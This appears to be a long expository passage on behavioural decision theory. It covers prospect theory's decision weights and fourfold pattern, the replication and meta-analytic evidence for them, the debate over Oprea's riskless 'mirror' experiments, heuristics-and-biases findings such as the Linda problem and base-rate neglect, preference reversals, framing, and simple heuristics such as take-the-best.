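Suppose a ticket has a 10% chance of $100, a 40% chance of $50 and a 50% chance of nothing. The $100 gets a weight of w(10%) = 0.19. The $50 gets w(50%) − w(10%) = 0.42 − 0.19 = 0.23. Winning nothing gets the remaining 0.58. For gambles without losses, the weights now always add up to 1, so the absurd ticket is again worth between $91 and $100. For losses, the calculation starts from the worst outcome instead of the best. If a gamble includes both gains and losses, the person values the two parts separately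 and adds them.

In this version, the weight given to a 10% chance now depends on how its prize ranks among the others. The weight is high if the prize is the best one and much lower if it is in the middle of the range. The $50 prize in the example has a 40% chance but a weight of only 0.23.

The 1992 version also covers bets without stated odds, because it can attach weights directly to events, and these weights don't have to add up as probabilities do. In Ellsberg's urn, red can have more weight than black while "black or yellow" has more than "red or yellow", so the theory can account for both of the popular bets. But Tversky and Kahneman acknowledged that the new version could no longer explain why people sometimes choose an inferior gamble when its inferiority is hard to see.

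### The fourfold pattern

Prospect theory's most distinctive prediction is that people's attitude to risk depends both on whether they stand to gain or lose and on whether the chance is small or large. These are the sure sums that the median student in the 1992 experiment found equivalent to each gamble:

| | 5% chance | 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Winning $100 | As good as $14 (average payout $5): seeks risk | As good as $78 (average payout $95): avoids risk |
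| Losing $100 | As bad as losing $8 (average loss $5): avoids risk | As bad as losing $84 (average loss $95): seeks risk |

A person with this pattern buys both lottery tickets and insurance. They also accept a low settlement when they would probably win in court, and refuse a fair one when they would probably lose. To explain why someone would both gamble and insure, Friedman and Savage needed a utility curve with concave and convex sections. In prospect theory, people do both because they give small probabilities too much weight.

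The formulas give $10, $77, $8 and $83 for the four gambles in the table. Three of these are very close to the median students' valuations, but the median student valued the small chance of winning at $14, well above $10. The fit is also loose for gambles that mix gains and losses. The median student would accept an even chance of losing $100 only if the other side of the bet paid at least $202, whereas the formulas give about $274. One reason may be that each number in the formulas is a separate median, so together the numbers may not describe any one student.

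Of the 25 students, 22 showed all four parts of the pattern. But their individual answers were noisy. When they valued the same gamble again in a later session, the correlation with their earlier answers averaged only 0.55. There was also no sign that students had a general taste for risk, since those who were cautious about likely gains were not especially cautious about likely losses.

Higher stakes don't seem to remove the pattern, at least for small chances of winning. Tversky and Kahneman cite an experiment in Beijing in which Steven Kachelmeier and Mohamed Shehata paid students about three times their normal monthly income in one session. Even then, the students valued a 5% chance of winning at about three times its average payout.

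### What the theory keeps from expected utility

Prospect theory has the same overall form as expected utility theory. The person still multiplies, adds up the products and takes the option with the largest total. The total is now

π₁·v(x₁) + π₂·v(x₂) + …

where π is the decision weight. Since each option gets a single number, preferences among edited gambles still can't run in a circle, and anyone who follows the 1992 formula still prefers a better chance of the same prize.

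Kahneman and Tversky dropped the assumptions that people judge outcomes by their total wealth and weight them by their probabilities. As a result, they also gave up the independence axiom. The 1992 version of the theory keeps a weaker form of the axiom, which applies only when the possible circumstances have the same order from best to worst under each gamble. Kahneman and Tversky also dropped the assumption that people make the same choice when the same options are described differently.

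Prospect theory doesn't bear on the disagreement between causal and evidential decision theory, because it takes the probability of each outcome as given. In Newcomb's problem, someone could apply the weighting function to the 99% chance that the predictor foresaw their choice, or to their probability that the million is already in the box. The theory doesn't determine which probability they would use.

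It is also unclear whether the theory means that people actually multiply values by weights when they choose. The two phases sound like mental steps, and people might well notice themselves rounding odds or ignoring what two options share. But Tversky and Kahneman chose the weighting formula because it has only one adjustable number and fits the data well for probabilities between 5% and 95%. They called theories of choice "at best approximate and incomplete", and said that people facing a complex problem use various shortcuts that are hard to formalise.

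### How well the findings hold up

In Kahneman and Tversky's original experiments, between 64 and 141 people answered each question. Ruggeri et al. (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, repeated 17 of the questions with 4,098 people in 19 countries, changing only the currencies and amounts. The results matched for 94% of the questions. Kahneman and Tversky had based their argument on 13 comparisons between questions, and 12 of those replicated. However, 77% of the effects for individual countries and questions were smaller than in 1979.

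The replication is strong evidence that the patterns are real, but it is a weak test of the formula. Kahneman and Tversky designed the theory to fit people's answers to these questions, so the replication equally supports any rival theory that fits them.

The best evidence for the numbers in the formula comes from studies that pool earlier estimates. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) covers 607 estimates from 150 articles. The mean was 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true figure is between 1.82 and 2.10. On average, a loss counts about twice as much as a gain of the same size, a little less than the 1992 estimate of 2.25. The range is narrow because there are so many estimates, and it describes only the average, so individuals may still differ in how averse they are to losses.

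*Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) combines 812 estimates of the formula's other parameters, from 166 papers and about 52,000 participants. On average, the value function flattens for both gains and losses, and people respond too little to differences in probability, as prospect theory predicts. But the average exponent for gains works out at about 0.67, compared with the 1992 estimate of 0.88. If we ignore decision weights, a coin toss for $100 is worth about $45 with the old exponent and $36 with the new one.

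The individual estimates vary widely. Imai and colleagues can predict with 99% confidence that another study would find people responding too little to probability, but they can't say with any precision how much too little. They recorded many features of each study, such as the country, the participants and whether the choices were for real money. Together these explained about half of the variation in the curve of the value function, but only about a fifth of the variation in the weights.

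The best predictor of a study's estimates was how the researchers had measured people's preferences. For example, when participants chose from a list that set one gamble against a series of sure sums, they seemed to respond less to probability than when they made one choice at a time. Studies using another kind of list, in which the odds change from row to row, often found that people responded *too much* to probability. These studies differed in other ways as well, so the lists may not be the cause. But if the formula described fixed tastes, the format of the question shouldn't matter. (The next section discusses other cases in which it does.)

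### Gambles without the risk

If people give 5% chances too much weight because of how they feel about risk, the pattern should disappear when there is no risk. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, tested this with sets of 100 imaginary boxes. In one set, 90 boxes contained $25 and 10 were empty. Under one rule, the computer opened a box at random and paid the participant what was in it, so the set was an ordinary gamble with a 90% chance of $25. Under the other rule, the computer paid the average of all 100 boxes, so the participant received $22.50 for certain. Oprea called this a "deterministic mirror" of the gamble.

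A mirror has a correct price, and a participant who values it at anything else can lose money. On average, participants still overvalued mirrors with 10 full boxes and undervalued those with 90, as they did with gambles. They did the reverse for losses. They also turned down mirrors that mixed positive and negative boxes, even when the total was positive. Participants who showed the strongest patterns with gambles tended to show the strongest patterns with mirrors. Oprea concluded that much of what looks like a preference for or against risk is a mistake people make because the options are hard to value.

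In *Comment on Oprea's latest AER paper* (February 2025), Wu announced a critique written with Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn and Robert Walatka. They re-analysed Oprea's data and found that 75% of participants made at least one error on questions testing their understanding of the payment rules. Among the other 25%, the median participant valued mirrors correctly and gambles as prospect theory predicts. Simonsohn added on Data Colada, a blog about research methods, that 21% of Oprea's participants priced a 10% chance of $25 higher than a 90% chance. In earlier studies, about 3% of participants did so.

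Careless answers can produce the pattern that prospect theory predicts, so it matters whether participants were confused. Suppose four people in five correctly value the mirror with 10 full boxes at $2.50, and the fifth picks a number between $0 and $25 at random. The random answers average $12.50, so the group's mean is $4.50, and the group seems to overvalue small amounts. For the mirror with 90 full boxes, the mean is $20.50 instead of $22.50, so the group seems to undervalue large amounts. The median is correct in both cases.

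Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, objected that the questions were meant to train participants. The software corrected each wrong answer, and errors became much rarer as participants progressed, so one early mistake was a poor reason to exclude someone. Oprea also showed that the patterns remained among participants who made no errors when measured by the mean instead of the median. About three-quarters of wrong valuations erred in the direction prospect theory predicts, and the correlation between mirrors and gambles was about as strong as before.

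These points don't rule out carelessness. Someone who picks a number at random for the mirror worth $2.50 has a 90% chance of picking one that is too high, so random answers also mostly err in the direction prospect theory predicts. And people who answer carelessly about mirrors will probably answer carelessly about gambles, which would produce the correlation. Oprea's shorter response, *Reply to Data Colada*, argued that the mirrors were meant to detect this kind of behaviour. It said that people take shortcuts when an option is hard to value, that some of these shortcuts amount to guessing near the middle, and that researchers have been reading the results as attitudes to risk.

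That leaves disagreement only about how much participants guessed in earlier experiments. The critics have the better case on this point, since far fewer participants in those experiments gave incoherent answers. The classic questions also only asked people to choose between two options. In 1979, 72% of participants preferred a 1-in-1,000 chance of $5,000 to $5 for certain, and 83% preferred losing $5 to a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $5,000. As with the common-ratio effect, guessing could have weakened those majorities but not produced them.

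Wakker (2025), an economist who has written a textbook on prospect theory, raised a different objection in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*. Wakker expects better experiments to find the patterns in mirrors, but thinks this would support the theory. Kahneman and Tversky never claimed that the patterns were rational or that they occurred only with risk. They derived the patterns from general facts about perception, such as that we notice changes more than levels. On this view, complexity helps to explain why people choose as prospect theory describes, and finding the same behaviour without risk is no reason to abandon the theory. This seems right as a defence of the formula, but in making it Wakker concedes Oprea's point that the formula may not measure anyone's taste for risk. Oprea, in turn, agrees that the patterns are real.

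Later experiments suggest that people do treat risk differently when they understand the task. In a 2025 experiment by Wu, participants made simple choices instead of setting prices. According to Data Colada, they took more risks with unlikely gains than with likely ones, but made no such distinction with riskless mirrors. Similarly, Bernheim and colleagues found that the pattern in their riskless tasks was far weaker among people who realised there was no risk. Wu's result only partly supported prospect theory, however, since only about half of the participants took the gamble with a 10% chance.

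### One rule or several causes

The weighting curve could have several sources besides a taste for risk, including imprecise perception. A person who has only a rough sense of what 5% means may adjust it towards more familiar, middling odds, just as someone guessing a stranger's age tends to avoid extreme guesses. Small probabilities then seem larger than they are, and large ones smaller. Imai and colleagues cite several models of this kind, along with a study by Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber in which people who were less certain of their answers tended to respond less to changes in probability.

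The economist Kip Viscusi proposed a simpler version in 1989, in which people average the stated probability with a starting assumption that every outcome is equally likely. If there are two outcomes and the assumption has a weight of a tenth, 5% becomes 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 50%, or 9.5%, and 95% becomes 90.5%. Certainty stays at 100%, so the step from 95% to 100% looks larger than it is. LMU's *New Publication in Journal of Risk and Uncertainty* (2026) announces an experiment by Johannes Jaspersen, Christian König-Kersting and Marc Ragin that supports this theory and connects it to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a starting number.

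If these explanations are right, the weights should change when people understand the odds better, and some evidence suggests that they do. Imai and colleagues describe an experiment by Oprea and Ferdinand Vieider in which participants saw a full description of each gamble and also some sample draws from it. The draws added no information, but participants stopped underreacting to probability. If people applied a fixed weighting function to whatever odds they believed in, the redundant draws should have made no difference. Many studies in which people must learn the odds by sampling even find the opposite curve, with too little weight on small probabilities.

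The weighting function probably summarizes several things that people do with numbers, including some that depend on the experiment. Nathan Berg and Gerd Gigerenzer regard the whole theory as another as-if model. That is a fair description of the multiplying and adding, since good predictions are no more evidence that people do these calculations than they were for expected utility. There is better evidence that the reference point is part of how people think. Participants who imagined receiving $1,000 and those who imagined receiving $2,000 had the same final sums to choose from and the same even odds, so probability weighting cannot explain why one group played safe and the other gambled. They must have been responding to whether the choice looked like a gain or a loss.

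## Biased judgements and preferences that depend on the question

Expected utility theory and prospect theory both require the probability of each outcome and how much the person values it. Causal and evidential decision theory also require probabilities, though they differ on which ones to use. In most of the experiments described so far, the researchers stated the odds and studied what people did with them. Outside the laboratory, people have to judge the odds themselves, and often they also have to work out what they want. If their judgements or preferences change with the wording of the question, it is unclear which probabilities and values to use in the formula.

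### Answering an easier question

In 1974 Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people judge probabilities with a few heuristics, which are simple rules that ignore part of the information. They compared this to judging how far away a mountain is by how blurred it looks. Blur is usually a good guide, but relying on it makes mountains seem too distant on hazy days and too close on clear ones. To find heuristics of judgement, they looked for the similar errors these would cause. Their approach became known as the heuristics-and-biases programme.

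Kahneman (2018), in the published text of his Nobel lecture, gives a later definition of heuristics that he developed with Shane Frederick. Someone faced with a hard question answers an easier, related one, usually without noticing. In the availability heuristic, for example, a person estimating how many long-distance relationships end within a year may rely on how easily quick break-ups come to mind. In the representativeness heuristic, people judge how likely someone is to belong to a group by how closely that person resembles a typical member.

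The 1974 article also counted anchoring as a heuristic. Tversky and Kahneman spun a rigged wheel that stopped at either 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of the United Nations' member countries were African. The median estimate was 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65. Kahneman's later definition of a heuristic leaves anchoring out, because these people were answering the question they were asked and the wheel only made one possible answer more prominent.

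Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested availability by asking students how many seven-letter words ending in "-ing" they would expect in four pages of a novel. The median estimate was 13.4. Other students estimated the number of seven-letter words with "n" in sixth place, and their median was 4.7. Every seven-letter word ending in "-ing" has "n" in sixth place, so the second estimate should have been at least as high as the first, but "-ing" words are easier to think of.

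To test representativeness, Kahneman and Tversky wrote a sketch of Tom W., a fictional graduate student who was intelligent, orderly and not very interested in other people. One group ranked nine fields of study by how much Tom resembled a typical student in each. Another group estimated how many students each field had. Tom tended to resemble students in the smaller fields more, with a correlation of −0.65 between similarity and estimated size.

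A third group, graduate students in psychology, ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be studying them. They knew that the sketch dated from Tom's schooldays and relied on dubious personality tests, so they had good reason to go mainly by the size of each field. But their ranking matched the resemblance ranking almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.97. Psychologists call this base-rate neglect because the students ignored the base rate, the share of all students in each field.

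### Linda

One could say that these students merely trusted the sketch too much, but that defence fails for Tversky and Kahneman's best-known problem. It describes Linda, a bright and outspoken woman of 31 who studied philosophy, cared about discrimination and took part in anti-nuclear protests. Of 142 undergraduates, 85% thought it more probable that Linda was both a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller.

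Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the longer statement cannot be more probable, whatever someone believes about Linda. No set of probabilities fits the majority's answer, just as no set of utilities fits the common-ratio switch. Tversky and Kahneman called the mistake the conjunction fallacy. They then tried, with what they described as "increasingly desperate manipulations", to get people to avoid it:

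| Version of the problem | Share who favoured the longer statement |
|---|---|
| Pick the more probable statement | 85% |
| Rate how likely each statement is, from 1 to 9 | 82% |
| Rate them, with the shorter statement saying "whether or not" she is a feminist | 57% |
| Pick the statement to bet on for a $10 prize | 56% |
| Rate them, as a graduate student with several statistics courses | 36% |

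The betting version is the most relevant to decision theory, because Savage's method infers a person's probabilities from their bets. The $10 was imaginary, but another experiment used real money. Students chose a sequence of colors and could win $25 if it came up during 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red-green-red-red-red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start, which looks more typical of a mostly green die but can only come up if the shorter one does too. Of the students who played for real money, 65% bet on the longer sequence.

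### Counting people

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued in 1991 that many of these errors shrink or disappear when the problem is stated in numbers of people instead of probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman had already found an example. They asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 *and* had had one. 65% of students wrongly gave a higher figure for the second question. Only 25% made this mistake when the questions were about how many of 100 men fit each description, and only 11% did when students also estimated how many of the men were over 55.

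But the extra question about age helped with percentages too, reducing errors from 65% to 31%. Counts may therefore help mainly by making it obvious that one group of men is part of another. *Frequency formats, probability formats, or problem structure?* supports this explanation. It found that either format could reduce conjunction errors, and that counts helped only when people knew what group they were counting from.

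Researchers have studied counts most thoroughly in problems about base rates. In a typical one, 1% of women have breast cancer. A mammogram is positive for 80% of women with cancer and 9.6% of women without it. What is the chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer? The answer comes from Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence:

P(cancer | positive) = (0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) ≈ 7.8%

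Many people give a much higher figure, often close to 80%. Out of every 1,000 women, 10 have cancer. Eight of those 10 test positive, as do 95 of the other 990. So 8 of the 103 women who test positive have cancer, which is again 7.8%.

Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage found in 1995 that 22% of answers were correct when problems gave probabilities and 48% when they gave counts, according to *The Use of Visualizations to Improve Bayesian Reasoning*. Later studies have confirmed the improvement. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* reports that medical students gave 7% correct answers with probabilities and 45% with counts, and *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers* reports 20% and 39% for managers. In *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*, Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson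 (2026) cite meta-analytic averages of 4% and 24%.

Counts help, but about three-quarters of people still get the answer wrong. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage think counts help because human minds evolved to learn from events as they happened, one at a time. Their critics think counts just make it easier to see which group is part of which. The improvement alone doesn't show who is right, because the version with counts also requires less arithmetic.

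### The dispute over "and"

Asking for counts also seemed to solve the Linda problem. When Ralph Hertwig and Gigerenzer asked people how many of 200 women like Linda were bank tellers and how many were feminist bank tellers, the fallacy disappeared. Kahneman and Tversky replied that people who see both questions can notice that one group includes the other. When they put the questions to separate groups, the average estimate was again higher for "bank tellers and active feminists" than for "bank tellers". Hertwig objected that "and" is ambiguous, since someone who invites "friends and colleagues" to a party is inviting both groups, not just the colleagues who are also friends.

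Hertwig and Kahneman then agreed to run experiments together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. They asked separate groups how many of 100 people like Linda fitted each description (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001, *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*). To remove the ambiguity, Hertwig proposed "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement". His wording made no difference in the first experiment, where the average estimates were 25 for bank tellers and 40 for the combination with either wording. The second experiment left out an unrelated question about high school teachers, and Hertwig's wording eliminated the effect; the averages were 21 and 22. In the third, Kahneman added several unrelated questions and the effect returned. Hertwig and Kahneman still disagreed about what the results meant.

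Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated the test with 1,032 people and no unrelated questions. The average estimate was 10 for bank tellers, 19 for "bank tellers and feminists" and 20 for Hertwig's kind of wording. They had about 250 people in each group, compared with about 96 in the 2001 experiment where the wording had mattered, so their result is better evidence. It suggests the ambiguity of "and" doesn't explain the effect. However, they found no effect for James, a rebellious dropout from a bohemian family. People thought slightly fewer of 100 men like James would be "Republicans and artists" than Republicans.

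The conjunction effect is real, but it depends on the description and on whether people compare the two groups directly. When separate groups of participants gave the two estimates, no individual contradicted themselves. Tversky and Kahneman thought these experiments were closer to everyday life, where a doctor or judge usually considers one possibility at a time. If they are right, a person may have one probability for an event when it comes up alone and another when they see it beside a broader one.

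### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found a similar problem with preferences in 1971. They used pairs of bets with about the same average payout, such as these:

- Safer bet: a 35-in-36 chance of winning $4, otherwise lose $1
- Long shot: an 11-in-36 chance of winning $16, otherwise lose $1.50

Participants chose between a safer bet and a long shot in each pair, and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet if they owned it. Many chose the safer bet but priced the long shot higher. Of 173 students, 127 did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safer bet.

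The economists David Grether and Charles Plott ran experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics", as they wrote in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979). They suspected that people hadn't thought hard about imaginary bets, so they paid some participants according to their answers. To get honest prices, economists usually draw an offer at random. If the offer is at least the participant's price, the participant sells the bet for that offer, and otherwise plays it. Participants who name too high a price may miss a good offer, while those who name too low a price may have to sell for less than the bet is worth to them.

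The reversals persisted when participants were paid. Participants who had chosen the safer bet priced the long shot higher 56% of the time without payment and 70% of the time with it. But the paid group chose the safer bet less often, so these reversals made up about a quarter of all pairs in both groups. Even so, economists have often taken the higher percentage to mean that incentives made the reversals worse. The opposite reversal was much rarer.

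Braga (2003), in *Preference Reversal*, points out that the pattern seems to imply either that people's preferences run in a circle or that their prices don't express the same preferences as their choices. In the first case, if someone thinks the long shot is exactly as good as $5 and the safer bet exactly as good as $3.50, they prefer the long shot to $4 and $4 to the safer bet, yet they chose the safer bet over the long shot. The second case would violate procedure invariance, the requirement that equivalent ways of asking for a preference should get the same answer.

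Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman separated these explanations in 1990 by also offering people a choice between each bet and a sum of money between the two bets' prices. Only about a tenth of the reversals were circular. In about two-thirds, people had simply overpriced the long shot. They might say it was worth $5 but choose $4 over it.

This is a problem for prospect theory as well as for expected utility theory. Both give each bet a single value, so a person should also set a higher price on the bet they choose. A defender of prospect theory could say that people's reference point changes when they imagine owning the bet, but the theory has no rule for when this happens.

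As with the common-ratio effect, noise may play a part. Collins and James (2015) argue that the reversals come from random variation in people's choices together with the difference between choosing and pricing. Experience also matters. Cox and Grether (1996) reduced the number of reversals, and in some experiments where people repeated the task with feedback, the remaining reversals went equally in both directions, as random errors might. These people may have been learning what they really wanted, or only what prices other people would pay.

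### Lives saved and lives lost

In Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 disease problem, only the description of the options changes. Participants chose between two programmes for fighting an outbreak that would probably kill 600 people. One group was told that the first programme would save 200 people, and that the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first programme. Another group was told that 400 people would die under the first programme, and that under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. In this group, 78% chose the second.

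The two groups had the same options, so preferences about how many people live or die can't explain the difference. According to prospect theory, the first group sees possible gains and avoids risk, while the second sees possible losses and takes risks. A collaboration of laboratories repeated the problem in 2014 with more than 6,000 people and found the same pattern, though the effect was about half as large.

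David Mandel argued in 2014 that the descriptions may not be equivalent, because people can take "200 people will be saved" to mean that *at least* 200 will be. This could explain some of the effect. The explanation is less plausible for the experiment in the previous section in which people imagined receiving $1,000 or $2,000, because they are unlikely to read "another $500" as $500 or more.

### Building a preference from memory

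Slovic and Lichtenstein concluded that people often construct a preference only when asked for one, and that the question influences which considerations they use. Someone pricing a bet may start from the largest prize, because the price and the prize are both in dollars, and then adjust too little for the chance of losing. This form of anchoring would explain why people overprice long shots in particular. Someone choosing between two bets has no reason to start from the prize, and may pay more attention to the chance of winning.

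The claim that people construct their preferences when asked is most plausible for unfamiliar trade-offs. People don't have to construct a preference for $4,000 over $3,000, but few have ever needed to know what an 11-in-36 chance of $16 is worth to them, or how many certain deaths are as bad as a risk of more deaths. The claim also fits the finding that estimates of prospect theory's parameters depend on how researchers measure them.

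Query theory, which psychologists introduced in 2007, is a more detailed account of how people construct preferences. According to the theory, people deciding between two options search their memory for reasons to choose one, then for reasons to choose the other. The first search makes it harder to remember reasons for the other option, so the option they consider first ends up with more support. The wording of the problem influences which option they consider first. Someone who reads about lives saved, for example, might start with reasons for the safe programme.

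Researchers test this by having people list their thoughts as they decide, then counting how many favour each option and how early they come. In *A meta-analysis of query theory, a psychological process account of framing effects*, Composto, Duncan and colleagues (2025) combined results from 27 papers. The framing of a choice affected the order of people's thoughts, with an average difference of 0.34 standard deviations between the two framings. If we pick one person at random from those who saw each framing, the one whose framing favours an option has about a 60% chance of considering it earlier than the other person, where 50% would mean no effect.

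That result doesn't prove that the order of thoughts affects the choice, because people who already lean towards an option might think of reasons for it first. Experiments in which the researchers controlled the order provide better evidence. Framing had an effect of 0.92 on choices when people thought in their natural order, and 0.39 when the researchers changed that order.

So the order of people's thoughts seems to matter a good deal, but more than a third of the framing effect remained. People made to start with reasons for the option they would normally consider last may also simply take those reasons more seriously, which could explain the reduction whether or not the order changes what they can remember. Two of the review's four authors, Eric Johnson and Elke Weber, also helped to develop the theory. Even so, researchers can test the mental steps that query theory proposes, whereas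 prospect theory explains the same choices with a number for loss aversion and doesn't explain where that number comes from.

### Slips and competence

In 1981 the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued that no experiment could show that people are fundamentally irrational. He borrowed a distinction from linguistics between competence, which is people's knowledge of the grammar of their language, and performance, which is what they say. Tired or distracted speakers produce ungrammatical sentences, but linguists still credit them with knowing the grammar. Cohen thought that errors in reasoning were also failures of performance.

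Cohen's main argument was that philosophers discover the standards of good reasoning by collecting people's considered intuitions about which inferences are correct and putting them in order. A psychologist who wants to describe people's competence has to use the same intuitions, so the standards and the competence have to match. As Sahlin, Wallin and Persson (2010) summarise it in *Decision Science*, we extract the norms from human reasoning, so nobody can demonstrate a discrepancy between the two.

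Some of Tversky and Kahneman's own results fit this view. They found that people generally accept the conjunction rule in the abstract. They also gave doctors a version of the Linda problem about patients' symptoms, and on average 91% committed the fallacy. When doctors in another group learned that they had made this mistake, most were surprised and dismayed, and none defended their answers.

But reflection doesn't always lead people to the rule. Tversky and Kahneman showed 58 students two arguments about Linda, one based on the fact that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller and one based on resemblance. The argument from resemblance convinced 65% of them. Cohen could reply that they hadn't thought for long enough, but if he says this whenever people endorse a mistake, no evidence could count against his view.

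Cohen's argument also does little to support decision theory as a description. Even if the doctors' competence was perfect, anyone who used the conjunction rule to predict their answers would usually have been wrong. And the argument is hard to apply to preferences. When someone chooses the safer bet but prices the long shot higher, there may be no fact about which answer is the mistake. Someone who notices the conflict can see that one answer should change, but the axioms don't determine which. Many people whose choices violate the independence axiom don't even agree that they should change anything.

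### Two systems of reasoning

Dual-process theories explain the same errors by dividing thinking into two kinds. System 1 is fast, automatic and effortless, while System 2 is slow, deliberate and able to follow rules. In Kahneman's account, people make mistakes about Linda because System 1 produces the impression that she resembles a feminist bank teller and System 2 fails to check it.

This could explain why training in statistics helps only sometimes. When Tversky and Kahneman had people rank eight statements about Linda, 85% of doctoral students in decision science committed the fallacy, about the same as undergraduates with no background in statistics (89%). When graduate students in the social sciences rated just the two crucial statements, only 36% did. On this view, the trained students knew the rule but needed a reminder to use it.

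Sahlin and colleagues object that dual-process theorists often keep the ideal reasoner of decision theory, rename it System 2, and attribute whatever doesn't fit to System 1. Most of the evidence for System 1 comes from experiments in which people broke the rules of probability or expected utility, and this evidence can't show that another system obeys them. A single system might make all the errors, or there might be more than two systems. Sahlin and colleagues also find it odd to suppose that people become ideal reasoners as soon as they have time, which they say would make each of us "half-angelic".

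Some evidence for the distinction doesn't depend on an ideal reasoner. For instance, people make more of the typical errors when they are in a hurry, which suggests that avoiding them takes time or effort. But this doesn't show that people who make the effort calculate expected utilities. Kahneman doesn't claim that they do, and says that the rules people apply deliberately are sometimes wrong.

Slow, deliberate reasoning can lead people away from a simple solution. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, studied how people went wrong on problems that gave them counts. Many had converted the counts into probabilities, which made the calculation harder.

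Fenwick and colleagues suggest treating the ability to solve these problems as expertise, like playing chess or reading X-rays. Training improves people's answers whether the problems are stated in counts or probabilities, and people with mathematical training can do well even with probabilities. On this view, someone who gets the mammogram problem right is using a method they have learned. They may have no such method for deciding how much they value a long shot, and no correct answer to practise on.

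## Simple rules suited to their surroundings

Tversky and Kahneman studied heuristics mainly through the mistakes they cause. Other researchers have asked when simple rules work well, and whether people use them instead of weighing outcomes by their probabilities. If people do, expected utility theory and prospect theory could both be wrong about how people choose, even when they predict the choice correctly.

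### Settling for good enough

In 1955 Herbert Simon objected that the standard theory of rational choice requires knowledge people don't have. Someone looking for a flat can't list every flat that will come up in the next year, let alone give each one a probability and a utility. Simon proposed that people set an aspiration level, such as two bedrooms for under $2,000 a month, and take the first option that meets it. He later called this satisficing. If nothing suitable turns up for weeks, they lower the level.

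Satisficing saves the flat-hunter time, so a defender of expected utility theory could say that it is a form of maximising. But to work out how long to search, the flat-hunter would have to estimate what the search will turn up, which is a harder calculation than the original one. Simon used the term "bounded rationality" for sensible behaviour by people with limited knowledge and computing power.

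Herbert Simon argued that the success of a rule depends on where people use it. Taking the first acceptable flat works well if most acceptable flats are about equally good, and badly if they vary a lot. Gigerenzer and his colleagues built a standard called ecological rationality on this idea, under which a rule is rational to the extent that it succeeds in the environment where people use it. They describe the mind as having an "adaptive toolbox" of heuristics, each suited to some environments and not others.

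By this standard, violating an axiom is a mistake only if it leaves the person worse off. Berg and Gigerenzer (2010), in *As-If Behavioral Economics*, complain that behavioural economists have documented many violations but have almost no evidence that people who commit them earn less, have worse health or die sooner.

### Take-the-best

Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein introduced take-the-best, the most thoroughly studied of these heuristics, in 1996, with the question of which of two German cities has more inhabitants. A person who doesn't know may still know some relevant facts, or cues, such as whether each city is the national capital, has a team in the top football league or has a university. Someone using take-the-best goes through the cues one at a time, starting with the most reliable. When they reach a cue that only one city has, they choose that city and ignore everything else.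 If no cue separates the cities, they guess.

A cue's reliability is the share of correct answers it gives among the pairs of cities it separates. If neither city is the national capital and only one has a top football team, the person chooses the city with the team. This holds even if the other city has a university and is the capital of its state, because no number of weaker cues can outweigh a stronger one.

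In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared take-the-best with two methods that use every cue, on 20 problems such as which of two schools has the higher drop-out rate. One was multiple regression, a standard statistical method that estimates the best weight for each cue. The other counted the cues in favour of each option and gave them all the same weight. The researchers set up each method using half of the cases in a problem, then tried it on both halves:

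| | Correct on the cases used to set it up | Correct on new cases | Average number of cues used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 75% | 71% | 2.4 |
| Equal weights | 73% | 69% | 7.7 |
| Multiple regression | 77% | 68% | 7.7 |

Regression did best on the cases it had been set up with and worst on new ones.

### Why ignoring information can help

Any sample of cases has some accidental patterns as well as real ones. A flexible method captures both, and the accidental patterns don't recur in new cases. Statisticians call this overfitting. They divide the average squared error of a prediction into three parts:

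error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the gap between the truth and a method's average prediction across all the samples one might have used. Variance is how much its predictions change from one sample to another, and noise is the part of the error that no method could predict. Ignoring information usually increases bias, but it can reduce variance by more.

Dividing money equally among the available options is an extreme case. Suppose someone is splitting their savings between two funds and doesn't know that the ideal split is 60% and 40%. If they divide the money equally, they are always 10 percentage points off. The bias is 10 and the variance is zero, so the average squared error is 100. Someone else estimates the ideal split from past returns. Their estimates are right on average, but because the sample is small, they typically miss by about 25 points, for an average squared error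 of 25², or 625. This kind of error shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so the second person would need more than six times as much data to do better than the first.

In 2009 Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal tested 14 methods of choosing investments on seven sets of data, and none consistently did better than dividing the money equally among the assets. They estimated that with 25 assets, the standard method would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of past returns to do better than equal division.

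Equal division does badly if the list of options is a poor guide to what the person needs. Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler reported in 2001 that employees of the airline TWA, whose pension plan offered five share funds and one other fund, had 75% of their money in shares. At the University of California, where the plan offered one share fund and four bond funds, employees had 34% in shares. The two groups are unlikely to have differed so much in how they felt about risk.

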